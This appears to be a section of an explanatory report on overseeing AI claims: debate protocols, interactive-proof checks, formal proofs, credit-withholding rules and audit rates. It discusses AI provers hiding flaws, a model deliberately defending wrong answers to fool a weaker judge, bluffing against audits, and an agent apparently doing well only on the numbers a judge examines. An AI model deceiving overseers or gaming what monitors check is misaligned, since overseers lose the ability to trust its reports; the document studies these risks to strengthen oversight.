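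Suppose an argument has five subclaims and one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 20% chance of being false. The prover can't do much better, because whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, and the estimate for a true subclaim is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next two rounds, the error shrinks to 4 points and then to less than 1, so the prover gains little from hiding it.

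The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. It reliably accepts only stable ones, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies. If each has at most a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that rules out ten rival explanations is more fragile, because a single mistake can defeat it. If each rival has a 2% chance of being the real explanation, the conclusion could have a 20% chance of being wrong. The official can tolerate at most 16.7%, so withholding judgement is sensible even though each step looks strong.

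The protocol would also be hard to use for training. In the proof, the compute the estimator needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can divide an argument into only a few pieces at a time. The theorem also guarantees an honest prover less reward as the debate gets deeper. With a stability of 4 and a depth of 3, the guaranteed reward is only 1/256 of the largest reward available in the final round, and inconsistent human judgements could easily obscure it. A later version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem.

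### Several small checks or one large one

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who decides whether to accept an AI system's claim by questioning the system and checking the details it provides. Each passed check counts as evidence for the claim, and the person accepts it once there is enough. They reject it if a check fails or if they run out of checks first, so a rejection doesn't always mean the claim is false.

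One paper compares two ways to check whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The reviewer must have at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Multiplying the tables again would catch every error, but the paper assumes that the reviewer carries out such a large check correctly only 93.8% of the time.

Another way to check a claimed matrix product is to run several small tests. In each one, the reviewer multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time.

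| | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| One large check | up to 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five small checks | up to 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

Five small checks meet both targets, while the large one doesn't. With four small checks, an overseer could accept too many wrong products, and with six, they could reject too many right ones. The large check also meets both targets if its assumed mental load is halved, so the comparison depends on how hard that check is.

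The small checks work well here because each one tests the whole product. They work much less well on a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict, because a randomly chosen requirement has only a 1% chance of revealing it. If the reviewer carries out 90% of the checks correctly, they would need 332 passed checks to reach the same 5% target, so checking all 100 requirements once would make more sense.

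The official can't apply either form of the method to the claim that "no other explanation fits the data". Nobody has a complete list of possible explanations, so nobody can know how likely a random check is to find one missing from the report.

The authors haven't tested the method on people. They cite earlier experiments in which each person judged only one step of an argument. Those judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

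They also ran simulations between AI models, without the prescribed checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. This rose to 9% when Sonnet was told that its opponent was a smaller model, though the increase could be due to chance. On a harder exam, where Sonnet wasn't trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Asking questions may therefore help little if the questioner can't judge the replies.

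### When a computer checks the proof

Easy checking is most complete in mathematics. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. The reader then doesn't have to follow the argument or trust the AI, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

A proof assistant checks a proof only against its formal statement, which may not mean what the mathematician intended. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for example, anything follows from them and the proof is worthless. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which could change the meaning of a formula about differences.

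A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to understand the subject. The sneaky prover's wrong equation is the same kind of error, because every later step can be correct while the solution answers the wrong question.

Formal proof would help the official less. A program could prove that none of ten listed explanations fits a particular statistical model of the admissions data. The official would still have to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the list is complete and whether the model describes the city.

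### No credit until someone checks

When a claim stays hard to check, overseers can also give the AI no credit for it until someone has checked it. Under this rule, an AI that writes "no other explanation fits the data" gets no more credit than one that writes "the data don't settle this", unless the first claim passes a check.

This changes the deterrence condition. An unsupported claim used to gain *g* whether or not anyone examined it. Now it gains *g* only if someone does, which happens with probability *r*, so it pays if

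*r* × *g* > *r* × *d* × *k*

The audit rate cancels out, so bluffing is worthwhile only if *g* > *d* × *k*. In the earlier example, *g* was 1, *d* was 0.4 and *k* was 10, so bluffing is never worthwhile, however rarely the overseer checks. Without the rule, the overseer had to check a quarter of the hard claims to remove the incentive to bluff. The rule still fails if checks are too weak, as when a detection probability of 0.05 brings *d* × *k* down to 0.5, below *g*.

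The rule also deprives the overseer of useful judgements. If the overseer examines one hard claim in ten, a correct hard claim usually earns no extra credit, so the AI has little reason to work on hard questions. It could learn to fill reports with citations and calculations without settling why admissions fell.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict checker left 126 of the 211 labelled results uncertified, although 80 of those 126 were traceable. A reader who used only certified results would avoid the 46 untraceable ones but lose the 80 traceable ones. This restriction is worthwhile only if accepting an untraceable result does at least 1.7 times as much harm as accepting a traceable one does good. With the official's loss of 1,000 and gain of 200, the ratio is 5, so the restriction is worthwhile. Someone looking for promising ideas to test might prefer to keep all the results.

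Treating an unchecked claim as false would be worse, since most of the uncertified claims were traceable. In training, it could also teach the AI to avoid making correct claims that nobody had time to check.

The prover-verifier experiment used a reward close to this rule. In the version that best improved legibility, a solution the verifier scored below average received a flat penalty even if it was correct. This may help explain the legibility tax. Kim and Lee suggest the tax may also arise because the model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Their two-model design avoids most of the trade-off by rewarding correctness first and checkability later, but it needs known answers.

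### Whether the pressure moves to other claims

Making citations and calculations easier to check doesn't by itself increase the incentive to bluff about causes, because the condition for deterring bluffs applies separately to each kind of claim.

Easier checks could even reduce the pressure by saving time. In the earlier risk-weighted audit, citations and calculations took up 32 of the department's 58 hours, which left time to check only 13% of the hard claims. If software checked the citations and calculations, the department could spend all 58 hours on hard claims and check 29% of them, above the 25% needed for deterrence. If the department instead cut those 32 hours from the audit, the rate would stay at 13%.

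Training an AI with a stronger reward for traceable numbers could make its causal judgements worse if those judgements remain as poorly checked as before. The multitask model predicts that the AI will shift effort towards the numbers whenever the two compete. A developer could test this by measuring numerical and causal errors before and after adding a traceability reward.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5, one of the agents in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, shows what a shift like this might look like. The AI judge examined only a few important numbers in each paper, and Opus did well on these, failing 14% of the relevant tests. Its overall integrity score was about the same as that of OpenAI's Sol 5.6, but the strict checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's.

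Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus gets its headline numbers right while many of its other numbers are hard to trace. Some of the uncertified numbers were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, which the checker handles badly. The study doesn't show that Opus had information about which numbers the judge would examine.

Overseers may also trust unchecked claims too much. If software marks 35 of the asthma report's 40 claims as verified, the official may trust the other five more, even though the software hasn't tested them. The word shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested may have had a similar effect. The report could label the five untested claims "not checked" and put them next to the conclusion that depends on them.
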